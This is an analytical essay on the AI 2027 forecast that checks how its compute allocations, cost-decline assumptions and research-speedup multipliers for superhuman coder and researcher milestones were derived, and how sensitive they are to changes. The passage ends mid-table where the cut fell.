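| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
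| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of his forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". His starting figure of 1% for 2024 comes from a rough calculation about OpenAI, whose staff were using early versions of its models. He assumed that 1,000 H100s would cover this use. With 1,000 employees, that came to about 16 minutes of text generation per person per day, which seemed reasonable to him. He thought OpenAI was using 250,000 chips, so 1,000 was 0.4% of the total, which he rounded up to 1%.

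The AI workers' share of compute levels off at 6%, though he expected it to grow as models improved and employees ran more copies of them. It levels off because AI workers and experiments compete for chips. Once labour is plentiful, another chip is more useful running an experiment than running another AI researcher who has to wait for one. The experiments' share therefore rises almost sixfold between 2026 and late 2027, while the AI workers' share barely changes.

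The definition thus contains a prediction about how companies will behave. If the prediction is wrong, the milestone may not coincide with the events it is meant to mark. Suppose that by 2027 companies find it worthwhile to spend 15% of their compute on AI workers, and that one of them has a model that can supply the full workforce on 10%. That company would have the coding labour that the scenario attributes to an SC, but its model would not count as an SC because it needs too much compute. If companies instead spent only 2%, one of them might have a model that could supply the workforce on 5% but never run it at that scale. That model would count as an SC, but the company would not get an SC's worth of work from it.

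### How AI companies divide their compute

Public figures from 2025 and 2026 cover broader categories than Dean's. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, split roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, a larger share had gone to R&D. Dean had expected the leading company to use 30% of its compute to serve customers in 2025 and 28% in 2026, so on this evidence the share serving customers was larger than he projected.

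An even split of compute between R&D and inference doesn't show how much goes to internal agents. The R&D half includes training runs and experiments too, and a company might count the agents its engineers use under either heading. Epoch AI has also compared the compute used for final training runs with all R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the Chinese companies' stock market filings. That comparison separates the training of released models from other R&D, but it doesn't isolate the compute used by internal agents either.

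Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Meta's employees consumed 73.7 trillion AI tokens in 30 days. This averages 28 million tokens per second, about a third of the 80 million per second that OpenBrain's 200,000 instances would produce. The comparison probably overstates Meta's relative use of computing, because "consumed" may include text that the models read, which takes less computing than text they write. The token count also doesn't show what share of Meta's compute was involved, particularly if another company's chips ran the models.

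The total amount of compute is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while AI 2027 gives one company 10 million in 2027. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, it would reach 6.8 million, close to Dean's 7 million for early 2027.

Spending figures show roughly how demanding the 5% limit is. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If all of this paid for chips, 5% would be $2 billion, which would rent about 67,000 H100s for a year at $3.39 an hour. At ten chips per agent, those could run 6,700 agents, or 30 for each of about 220 researchers. At Dean's lower prices, the same money would cover about 600 researchers.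 A company with this budget and a larger research staff would need a model that ran on fewer chips per agent than OpenBrain's.

The size of the "compute budget" can be unclear, because the SC definition does not specify which chips count. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's chips, so an AI workforce that took 5% of Google's compute would take more than 10% of DeepMind's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and share the revenue, and that it is debatable whether the chips used for this should count as the developers' own.

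H100-equivalents measure how much arithmetic a chip can do, but the speed of a running model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, solely because the hardware was better suited to running them.

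### One model in two companies

If the model at the imaginary company with 1,000 researchers needs 10 chips per agent, the company needs 300,000 chips to run 30,000 agents, which is 5% of its 6 million. A rival has the same model and the same number of researchers, but only 600,000 chips. On 5% of its compute it can run 3,000 agents, or three for each researcher, so only the first company has an SC. To run 30,000 agents, the rival would have to use half its chips, leaving far fewer for training, experiments and customers.

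If the definition used actual headcounts instead of projected ones, the rival could qualify by cutting its staff to 100 researchers, since its 3,000 agents would then be 30 times that number. The progress multiplier uses OpenBrain's projected staff and compute for every company, so the rival's model gets the same multiplier as the first company's.

This makes the multiplier a better measure of the rival's model. It indicates how much that model would speed up research at a company like OpenBrain, not how fast the rival's own research is going. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the approach "trades off against the relevance to the particular situation", and they were unsure what was best.

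It is also unclear whether the rival has an SC. For the milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland's note mentions only the projected headcount, while the definition refers to the company's own compute budget. If the rival's own budget applies, it does not have an SC. If the milestones also use OpenBrain's compute, the rival has an SC but lacks the compute to run it at the required scale.

Projections made in 2025 also go out of date. A judge deciding whether a company has reached the milestone would have to estimate how many researchers it would have employed without automation. That estimate gets harder each year as AI affects hiring. If the projected compute is also fixed, a company could fail to build the expected data centres and still pass, because the test would use the projected compute rather than what the company actually has.

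### The months between skill and affordability

The deployment conditions also delay the forecast arrival of the SC. The table gives the estimates for Lifland and Jurkovic's "cost and speed" step, the time needed to go from human cost and speed to the full SC workforce.

| Forecast | Median, in months | 80% interval, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Jurkovic | 6 | 1 to 36 |
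| FutureSearch | 13.5 | 4.5 to 36 |
| Time-horizon method | 4 | 0.5 to 30 |

Lifland started from Epoch AI's finding that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50, or 200 for trends that began in 2024 or later. He expected SC costs to fall faster because the price data left out savings from using fewer tokens on a task. The trends also started below human cost, and he thought a newly possible and very expensive ability would get cheaper more quickly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched the older one at about a tenth of the cost after four months. He discounted that result because the improvement between the two versions was unusually large.

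From this he estimated that a 30-fold fall in cost would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years. He then considered whether speed would rise as cost fell. In Epoch AI's examples, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed, because most of the saving came from cheaper tokens. On RE-Bench, the saving came from using fewer tokens, so the tasks got faster and cheaper together. He thought the SC would be more like RE-Bench, but he widened his range to between 0.1 and 4 years to allow for the pattern in Epoch AI's examples.

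The model represents the range of 1 to 48 months with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the square root of the product of the two ends, √(1 × 48), or about 6.9 months. If Lifland had chosen 3 months as the lower end, the median would have been 12, so the 6.9-month figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

Jurkovic largely agreed with Lifland. He noted that GPT-4o mini cost $0.60 per million output tokens, while GPT-4, with similar benchmark performance, had cost $60 about a year and a half earlier. He estimated that prices fall roughly tenfold a year, which is slower than those two prices imply. His best guess was that the first systems with an SC's skill would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to cost less per hour of work than a human engineer. But he also thought developers might never let costs rise that high, in which case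 the first such system could be cheap from the start.

FutureSearch's forecasters were less willing to assume that extra speed would add no cost. If it added none, the company would need a 30-fold fall in cost, which would take about 10.5 months if costs fell 50-fold a year. If it did add cost, the company might have to pay separately for 30 times as many agents and 30 times the speed, which the forecasters treated as a 900-fold fall in cost. That would take about three years if costs fell 10-fold a year. They considered this too pessimistic and also tried a middle case in which the AI was already five times as fast as a person. The remaining 180-fold fall would then take a little over two years at the same rate. Their estimate of 13.5 months is much closer to the first calculation than to the others.

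The time-horizon method extends a trend that METR measured in the length of tasks AI can complete. It gives the shortest gap because, on METR's tasks, AI was already perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average and about five times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore cut the 6.9 months by roughly half.

### The same sum with 2026 prices

More recent data suggest a longer gap than Lifland's median. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. On one of them, a test of PhD-level science, scoring 75% cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold fall takes log 30 / log 13 = 1.33 years, or about 16 months.

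The table repeats the sum for other rates. The last column uses FutureSearch's pessimistic case, in which speed does not come free.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Months for a 30-fold fall | Months for a 900-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress* (2025), low end | 25 | 51 |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, high end | 18 | 35 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 16 | 32 |
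| 50-fold | Epoch AI, earlier median | 10 | 21 |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 9 | 19 |

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The cost of an AI that has just acquired an SC's skill would therefore start out falling at the faster rate. If the rate slows steadily between those two figures, a 30-fold fall takes just under a year, which is probably a better estimate for the SC than 16 months.

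However, prices may not be a good guide to a company's own costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A company running its own model internally doesn't pay that premium, so its costs might fall more slowly than prices. One reader of their article objected that investors' money also subsidises prices. Another argued that retries, checking and human approval make up much of the cost of finished work, and that these will get cheaper more slowly than benchmark answers. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes the benchmarks as covering mathematics, science and games of skill, so they are only indirect evidence about a coder.

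The AI's starting cost matters as much as the rate at which it falls. If the AI is already 5 to 10 times cheaper than a person when it acquires the skill, as it was on METR's tasks, its cost has to fall only another three- to sixfold. At 13-fold a year, this takes 5 to 8 months. If the AI starts out ten times more expensive than a person, as Jurkovic thought possible, its cost has to fall 300-fold, which takes 27 months.

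Suppose that an AI first matches the best engineer, at human cost and speed, in January 2027, and that AI progress does not speed up after that. With Lifland's median gap, the AI becomes an SC in August 2027, and with a gap of 16 months, in May 2028. The nine-month difference is as long as the period between the SC and superintelligence in the AI 2027 scenario.

The date of the milestone also depends on the 5% limit. If the number of chips needed per agent falls 13-fold a year, as prices do, a limit of 10% would bring the milestone forward by about three months, and a limit of 1% would delay it by seven or eight. The hypothetical rival with a tenth of the chips would see its copy of the same model become an SC about 11 months after the first company's.

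## How AI 2027 derived multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000

The number of copies, their speed and their share of compute determine when a company has an SC, but they have much less influence on the SC's published multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that multiplier by listing ways in which plentiful coding labour would help research and guessing how much each would help. They used several methods to estimate the SAR's multiplier, which depends far more on the required speed and number of copies. The multipliers for the SIAR and ASI build on the SAR's.

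### From coding 100 times as fast to research 5 times as fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the multiplier of 5 by first estimating the speedup in coding alone. They write that an SC speeds up coding at least 30 times "definitionally", and they raise the figure to about 100 to account for the number of agents and their skill. They don't say how much of this increase, a factor of about 3.3, comes from each.

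But coding is only part of research. If it took up half of each research cycle and nothing else changed, coding 100 times as fast would make the whole cycle just under twice as fast. To gain more, the company has to use its extra coding labour to get more out of its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much the company could gain in each of four ways, and how much it might lose because the agents are so alike.

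| Factor | Effect of having an SC | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | Chips can go to the most valuable project without standing idle while its team writes code | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams find cheaper versions of experiments, or do more research that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents catch bugs before a run, watch it and stop it once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
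| Fancier experiments | One experiment tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one model share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible priorities give the largest gain. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. If it got all of them today, it might work only 1.5 times as fast, because most of the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished, so the team could go about five times as fast. The other teams would lose their chips, so the estimated gain for the company as a whole is smaller.

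To combine the ranges, Kokotajlo and Lifland used Guesstimate, an online tool that draws random values from each range and multiplies them. The result was 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the ranges (the square root of one end times the other) gives the same figure:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

The interval is fairly narrow because the calculation treats the factors as independent, so a high value for one tends to offset a low value for another. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top.

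Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered what the list leaves out. An SC could improve models directly by building better training environments, and it would help somewhat with choosing experiments. But the time people need to think and plan might become a constraint sooner than expected, and a similar list for the SAR gave a figure they found implausibly high. After weighing these points, they settled on a multiplier of 5 for the SC.

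None of the five factors depends on the 30 copies, the 30-fold speed or the 5% of compute. The estimate of 100 supports the assumption that coding takes almost no time, but it isn't one of the numbers multiplied. The ranges could be the same if the agents were 15 times as fast, or if the company had 60 times as many agents as researchers. The list also doesn't include a deduction for the chips that the agents occupy. Kwa's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, by contrast, uses the increase in code as an input, so it changes whenever that input does.

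Interviews with researchers give some reason to doubt the larger gains. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). On flexible priorities, one view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, particularly for large experiments. Bugs waste little time in large experiments because teams usually run a smaller version first. Small experiments can also mislead. One researcher noted that some techniques work only in large models, and suggested that training on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2 though it improves GPT-4.

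Other answers in the same interviews support a larger multiplier. Writing the code is usually the slowest part of a small experiment, so a company that could code much faster could test many more ideas with small experiments. One researcher thought avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment on a misguided question, would save a great deal. But finding such mistakes takes research judgement, which an SC need not have.

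In his AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that the forecasters' later AI Futures Model gives a speedup of roughly 15 if coding labour becomes unlimited while research taste stays at today's level. By that estimate, an SC with a multiplier of 5 would provide about a third of the most that coding alone could give.

### A factor list for the SAR gives 417

An SAR can choose experiments as well as code them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list. They started from the SC's multiplier of 5 and added further gains:

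- 1.5 to 3 from still more flexible priorities
- 1.5 to 3 from debugging the design of experiments and stopping them early
- 1.5 to 3 from finding more ways to run small experiments
- 1.1 to 1.5 from fancier experiments
- 2 to 8 from putting a larger quantity of thought into choosing experiments
- 1.5 to 5 from thought of higher quality
- 0.3 to 1 for lack of diversity

The geometric midpoints of these ranges multiply to about 74, on top of what the SC already provides. The published total is 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the total "feels too high" and gave more credence to two other methods, which pointed to about 25.

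Rejecting the 417 casts some doubt on the SC's 5, because both come from the same kind of list. The final figure of 25 is roughly 417 to the power of 0.53, and applying the same correction to 5.8 would give the SC a multiplier of about 2.6. This comparison is rough, since most of the excess may come from the factors for research taste, which the SC's list doesn't include. More generally, the gains may overlap. A company that has already moved to smaller experiments has less compute to save by stopping them early, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the saving twice.

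Kokotajlo and Lifland saw signs of the same problem in the Forethought interviews. When they multiplied the researchers' estimates for individual gains, the average was 14, but the researchers' direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5. The individual answers are less consistent than those averages suggest. One researcher's factors, which included 10 for smaller experiments and 10 to 100 for better use of resources, multiply to well over 1,000, but that person's overall estimate was 20. Two others gave factors that multiply to only about 1.9 and 1.5, no higher than most of their overall estimates. The comparison is also imperfect because many of the factors referred only to the experimental part of a project.

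### Building up to 26 in steps

For the stepwise method, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined the company's existing staff and changed one thing at a time until they had a workforce of SARs.

| Change | Effect on progress | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Polls about having less compute, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming |
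| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight researchers |
| The workers are mostly copies of one model | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| All of the above | 26 (8 to 139) | Guesstimate |

Researchers who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of thought. To estimate how much this scarcity slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on two informal polls.

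In a Twitter poll about having ten times as much compute, 26% of 185 respondents expected their research to go less than 20% faster, 37% expected it to go more than twice as fast, and the rest expected something in between. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that ten times the compute would make them 1.18 times as fast. They also estimated the effect of having a tenth of the compute, which is the relevant case here. Their median estimate was that research would go at 60% of its current pace, but answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown.

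Researchers at frontier companies probably depend more on compute than the people in either poll, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. Their summary table presents the 40% as a survey result, but no poll produced it. They then extended it from a 10-fold cut in compute to a 30-fold cut by assuming that every 10-fold cut has the same proportional effect:

share of pace kept = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

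AI 2027 put the result at 22%, which gives 30 × 0.22 = 6.6, or about 7. The formula gives 26%, so the speedup should have been 7.8. This error matters much less than the choice of 40%. The Slack poll's median of 60% would give a speedup of 14, and its lowest answer of 20% would give 2.8.

Historical data don't settle how well labour can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Labour substitutes well for compute in its main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that case, extra labour would do little without more chips.

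The forecasters also disagreed about whether to raise the 7 because AI can work around the clock. Lifland favored about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because the poll questions concerned a tenth of the compute and he didn't want to extrapolate much further. Lifland's figure would have raised the total from 26 to about 37.

**Copies.** With 30 times as many workers, the company could have agents watch every experiment, check its design more carefully and debate what the results mean. It could also pursue research that needs few chips, such as theory. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would triple progress. Their later work on the parallel penalty supports a similar figure. At an exponent of 0.5, 30 times as many workers are equivalent to 5.5 times the speed, which yields 2.8 times the progress under the same assumption about scarce compute.

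To estimate the effect of skill, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed that it would go 4 times faster. The median of the eight responses was 6.25 times.

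A real company already employs some people who are better than its median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it falls halfway between the two imaginary companies on a logarithmic scale. Raising everyone to the top level would then speed up research by √6.25, or 2.5 times. The people surveyed were friends of the forecasters and were judging companies that nobody has observed, so the figure reflects the informed opinion of a small sample.

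**Diversity.** Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the copies' shared weaknesses would multiply progress by between 0.28 and 0.95. Their summary table gives the lower end as 0.25, which comes closer to reproducing their total. The geometric midpoint is then about 0.49, and 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

### Asking researchers about 30 copies at 30 times the speed

The other method that Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted starts from the Forethought interviews, whose central question happened to be close to the SAR definition. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked each researcher to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the copies had the same abilities as the people they replaced and could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. Compute for training and experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had extra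 chips to run the copies.

The researchers first considered one of their own projects that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. They then estimated how quickly the company would get through several years of ordinary progress in AI capabilities.

| Researcher | Speedup on the past project | Speedup of overall progress, by years of ordinary progress |
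|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years), 2 to 2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years), 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years) |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 (3 years), 5 to 10 (10 years) |

Most of the five researchers thought the time needed to run experiments was the main limit on further speed. Researcher 4 expected a large speedup at first and a much smaller one later, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow.

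Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers with a geometric mean of about 5. Taking the geometric mean of each researcher's figure for the shortest period gives the same result. With only five researchers, each has a large effect on the mean, which falls to 3.5 without Researcher 3 and rises to 6.7 without Researcher 1. Forethought warns that the interviewers found the researchers through their professional networks, and that the researchers' views probably best represent those who expect fairly fast progress.

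To turn the 5 into an SAR multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland first doubled it, because the interviews covered all AI progress and about half of that comes from training compute. They then multiplied the result by 2.5, because SARs are as good as the best researcher and the imagined copies were only as good as the people they replaced. This gave 25, and their simulation gave 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

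AI 2027 sets the SAR's multiplier at 25 and calls it surprising that the interview method and the stepwise method gave such similar answers. The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because both methods use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. The stepwise method also includes a discount factor of 0.49 for lack of diversity. The interview method has no such discount but needs one just as much, because the interviewees had imagined copies of a varied staff, and applying the 2.5 treats them all as copies of the best researcher. With the same discount, the interview method would give about 12, less than half the stepwise result.

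The interviews also provide no evidence about the 5% limit. In the scenario, the company is given the chips that run its copies, so the answers would be the same whether running them took 1% of its compute or 50%.

### How much of the 26 comes from deployment

The stepwise method multiplies separate factors, so it shows roughly how much of the SAR's speedup comes from copies and speed and how much from skill. This split depends on whether the diversity discount is counted with copies and speed or with skill.

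| Treatment of the diversity discount | Speedup from deployment | Speedup from skill |
|---|---|---|
| Counted with skill | 7 × 3 = 21 | 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 1.2 |
| Counted with copying | 7 × 3 × 0.49 ≈ 10 | 2.5 |

Counting the loss of variety with skill makes sense if the question is what happens when a company replaces its staff with an SAR. The average researcher gets better and the staff becomes less varied in a single step, for a net gain of only about 20%. But variety falls because the company runs one model many times, and a team of different people who were all as good as the best researcher would not have this problem. To explain the loss, it therefore makes sense to count it with copying. The case for counting it with copying is somewhat stronger, since developers might reduce the loss by training several different models without making any of them more skilled. Deployment accounts for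 most of the speedup under either treatment.

The factor of 7, and therefore the speedup of 10 or 21 from 30 copies at 30 times the speed, applies only if the AI speeds up the researchers' whole job, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. An SC has the same number of agents working at the same speed, but its multiplier is 5 because people still do much of the work besides coding. By these estimates, an AI with the ordinary skill of existing staff across the whole job would speed up research two to four times as much as an SC, even though the SC is a better coder.

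The whole job covers a very wide range of tasks. One reader commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* was startled to learn that an SAR might have to beat people at basically everything except vision. One of the forecasters replied that the milestones should cover everything that any researcher or engineer at an AI company currently does to improve AI's ability to do AI research. A single task that only people could do, such as approving large experiments, might therefore remove much of the 21, even if the number of copies and their speed stayed the same.

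On the same figures, if a company had an AI with an SAR's ability but could run only as many agents as it had researchers, at human speed, research would go only about 1.2 times as fast, because the factors for speed and copies would both be 1. The multiplier of 25 therefore depends on having both the ability and the workforce, and the split does not show what either would achieve without the other. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies from its definition of an SAR, so the original multiplier doesn't carry over to the current SAR milestone.

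### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

Deployment stays the same above the SAR, so further increases in the multiplier come only from skill. An SIAR exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median and best human researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much one such gap raises the multiplier.

The same survey of OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers supplied an answer. The 6.25-fold difference between a company of the best people and a company of median people covered both engineering and research taste. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this lower figure because SARs would already provide so much engineering labour that further improvements would probably have to come from elsewhere. Two gaps then give

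25 × 3.25² ≈ 25 × 10 = 250

Without rounding, the result would be 264. The choice between the two survey answers matters far more than the rounding, since using 6.25 would have given nearly 1,000.

Compute is fixed throughout, so the argument depends on AIs using better judgement to get more progress from the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that if an AI can choose experiments that are N times as valuable, research progresses N times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before. They also use this argument to answer people who expect the slowest step in research to cap the speedup. An AI that was terrible at coding could still more than double the pace of progress if it chose much better experiments.

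Squaring the 3.25 assumes that the next two gaps in skill are each worth as much as the gap between median and best researchers. Nobody can survey people about this, because no human researcher is that good. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that differences in research taste show no sign of shrinking near the top of the human range, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to the limits of intelligence. They think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. If each further gap were worth only a factor of 2, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100.

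The SIAR's multiplier depends closely on the milestone's definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the required skill at two gaps and took the value of a gap from the survey, so the increase from 25 to 250 follows by arithmetic. If they had set the required skill at one gap above the best researcher, the same method would have given about 80. The definition measures a gap by the value of a researcher's labour, leaving out limits on compute, whereas survey respondents estimated how much faster research would go. The two measures could give quite different numbers for the same two researchers.

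For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much further an AI would have to improve beyond an SIAR, using the jump from SAR to SIAR as their unit. They thought that comparing the AI with a whole field instead of one company's staff would require a bit less than one more jump, and that extending its skill to every cognitive task would require about half a jump. They put the total at 1.25 jumps. If each jump multiplies progress by 10, this gives a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, and a multiplier of around 4,400. They expected returns to diminish by then, so they lowered the factor to 8:

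250 × 8 = 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the increase from 250 to 2,000 "an 8x on SAR", but eight times the SAR's multiplier of 25 would be only 200, so they presumably meant the SIAR. No survey or separate calculation supports the reduction from 18 to 8. Part of the increase also comes from skills that have little to do with AI research. They assume that an AI has to become more capable in general before it can excel at every other profession, and that this also makes it a better AI researcher.

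The SIAR and ASI multipliers are calculated from the SAR's, so any part of the SAR's multiplier that comes from deployment also raises theirs. If the SAR's multiplier were 12, as the interview method suggests with the diversity discount included, the same steps would give 120 for the SIAR and 960 for ASI.

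## How far the multiplier moves when copies and speed change

The forecasters' surveys and formulas give a rough idea of how much an AI's multiplier should change if its abilities stay the same but it runs with more or fewer copies, or faster or slower, than its milestone requires. The SAR's multiplier is 25 with 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed. It would fall to about 9 with 10 copies at 10 times human speed, and rise to about 74 with 100 copies at 100 times human speed. Over the same range, the SC's multiplier would rise from about 3 to about 6. The SC's multiplier changes less partly because an SC speeds up only coding, and partly because the two calculations treat the shortage of compute differently.

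### Scaling the survey answer up and down

The SAR calculation starts from the estimate by Kokotajlo and Lifland that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would keep 40% of their pace. People who work 10 times as fast have a tenth of the compute for each hour of their own time, so they would make 10 × 0.4 = 4 times as much progress. If every tenfold cut in compute costs the same proportion, making everyone s times as fast multiplies progress by

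s × 0.4^(log s) ≈ s^0.6

where the logarithm is to base 10. Speeding everyone up 10, 30 and 100 times then gives about 4, 8 and 16 times the progress. The figure for 30 is slightly above AI 2027's 7 because it corrects the error in the original calculation. Under the rule, doubling the speed always adds about 50% to progress.

The table repeats the calculation for the Slack poll's lowest answer, 20%, and its median, 60%.

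| Pace kept with a tenth of the compute | Everyone 10 times as fast | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 60% | 6 | 14 | 36 |

Going from 10 times the speed to 100 times only doubles progress at 20%, but increases it sixfold at 60%. How much the choice of 30 matters therefore depends on an answer that the poll left very uncertain.

The same rule applies to extra copies once they are converted into serial speed. With a parallel penalty of 0.5, 10, 30 or 100 times as many workers multiply progress by about 2, 2.8 and 4. The combined multiplier is 8 for 10 copies at 10 times the speed, 22 for 30 copies at 30 times the speed, and 64 for 100 copies at 100 times the speed. The SAR's multiplier also includes factors for skill and lack of diversity, which stay the same, so it changes in proportion, to about 9, 25 and 74.

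A company can also meet only one of the two conditions. If its agents worked 30 times as fast but it had only 10 of them per researcher, an SAR's multiplier would be about 18. If it had 30 agents per researcher but they worked only 10 times as fast, the multiplier would be about 13.

The rule gets less reliable as the speedup grows. The poll asked about a tenfold cut in compute, so the figure for a 100-fold speedup applies that answer twice. The rule also has no upper limit. Speeding everyone up a million times would multiply progress by about 4,000 with no extra chips, which is hard to believe if researchers still have to run experiments.

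### A formula in which compute sets a ceiling

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025, does include a limit. It combines coding labour and experiment compute into "experiment throughput", the amount of useful experimentation a company gets done:

throughput = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is serial coding labour and C is experiment compute, each measured relative to the company without AI help. The model first raises compute to the power of 0.65, because doubling the chips less than doubles the useful experimentation. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the starting point. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the forecasters' median for it is about −0.155. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

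When ρ is negative, the scarcer input increasingly limits output. If compute stays fixed at 1 while coding labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and throughput approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). In the model, the rate of software progress is throughput times research taste, so if taste stays the same, the progress multiplier equals the gain in throughput.

The forecasters are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. As an illustration, take its geometric midpoint, √(2 × 201) ≈ 20. The calculation for the SC, whose 30 copies at 30 times the speed are worth 164 times the serial coding labour, then has four steps:

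- The ceiling fixes the weight on compute: α = 20^(−0.155) ≈ 0.629, which leaves 0.371 for labour.
- Raising the labour to the exponent gives 164^(−0.155) ≈ 0.454.
- The weighted sum is 0.629 + 0.371 × 0.454 ≈ 0.797.
- Raising the sum to the power of 1/ρ gives 0.797^(−6.45) ≈ 4.3.

The next table repeats these steps for other amounts of labour and for both ends of the interval. The last row, 900, is the amount of labour the SC's workforce would provide with no parallel penalty.

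| Serial coding labour | Multiplier with a ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 164 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| 900 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 18.8 |

The middle figure for the SC, 4.3, is close to the 5 in AI 2027. This agreement is mild support at best, because some of the same people chose the inputs to both and the ceiling of 20 is only a midpoint. With the ceiling of about 15 that Lifland recalled in his AXRP interview, the figure falls to 3.8.

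Uncertainty about the ceiling affects the multiplier more than the choice of 30 does. For a given SC workforce, raising the ceiling from 2 to 201 increases the multiplier more than sevenfold. Changing the workforce has a smaller effect, as the next table shows for a ceiling of 20 and a parallel penalty of 0.5.

| Copies per coder | 10 times human speed | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
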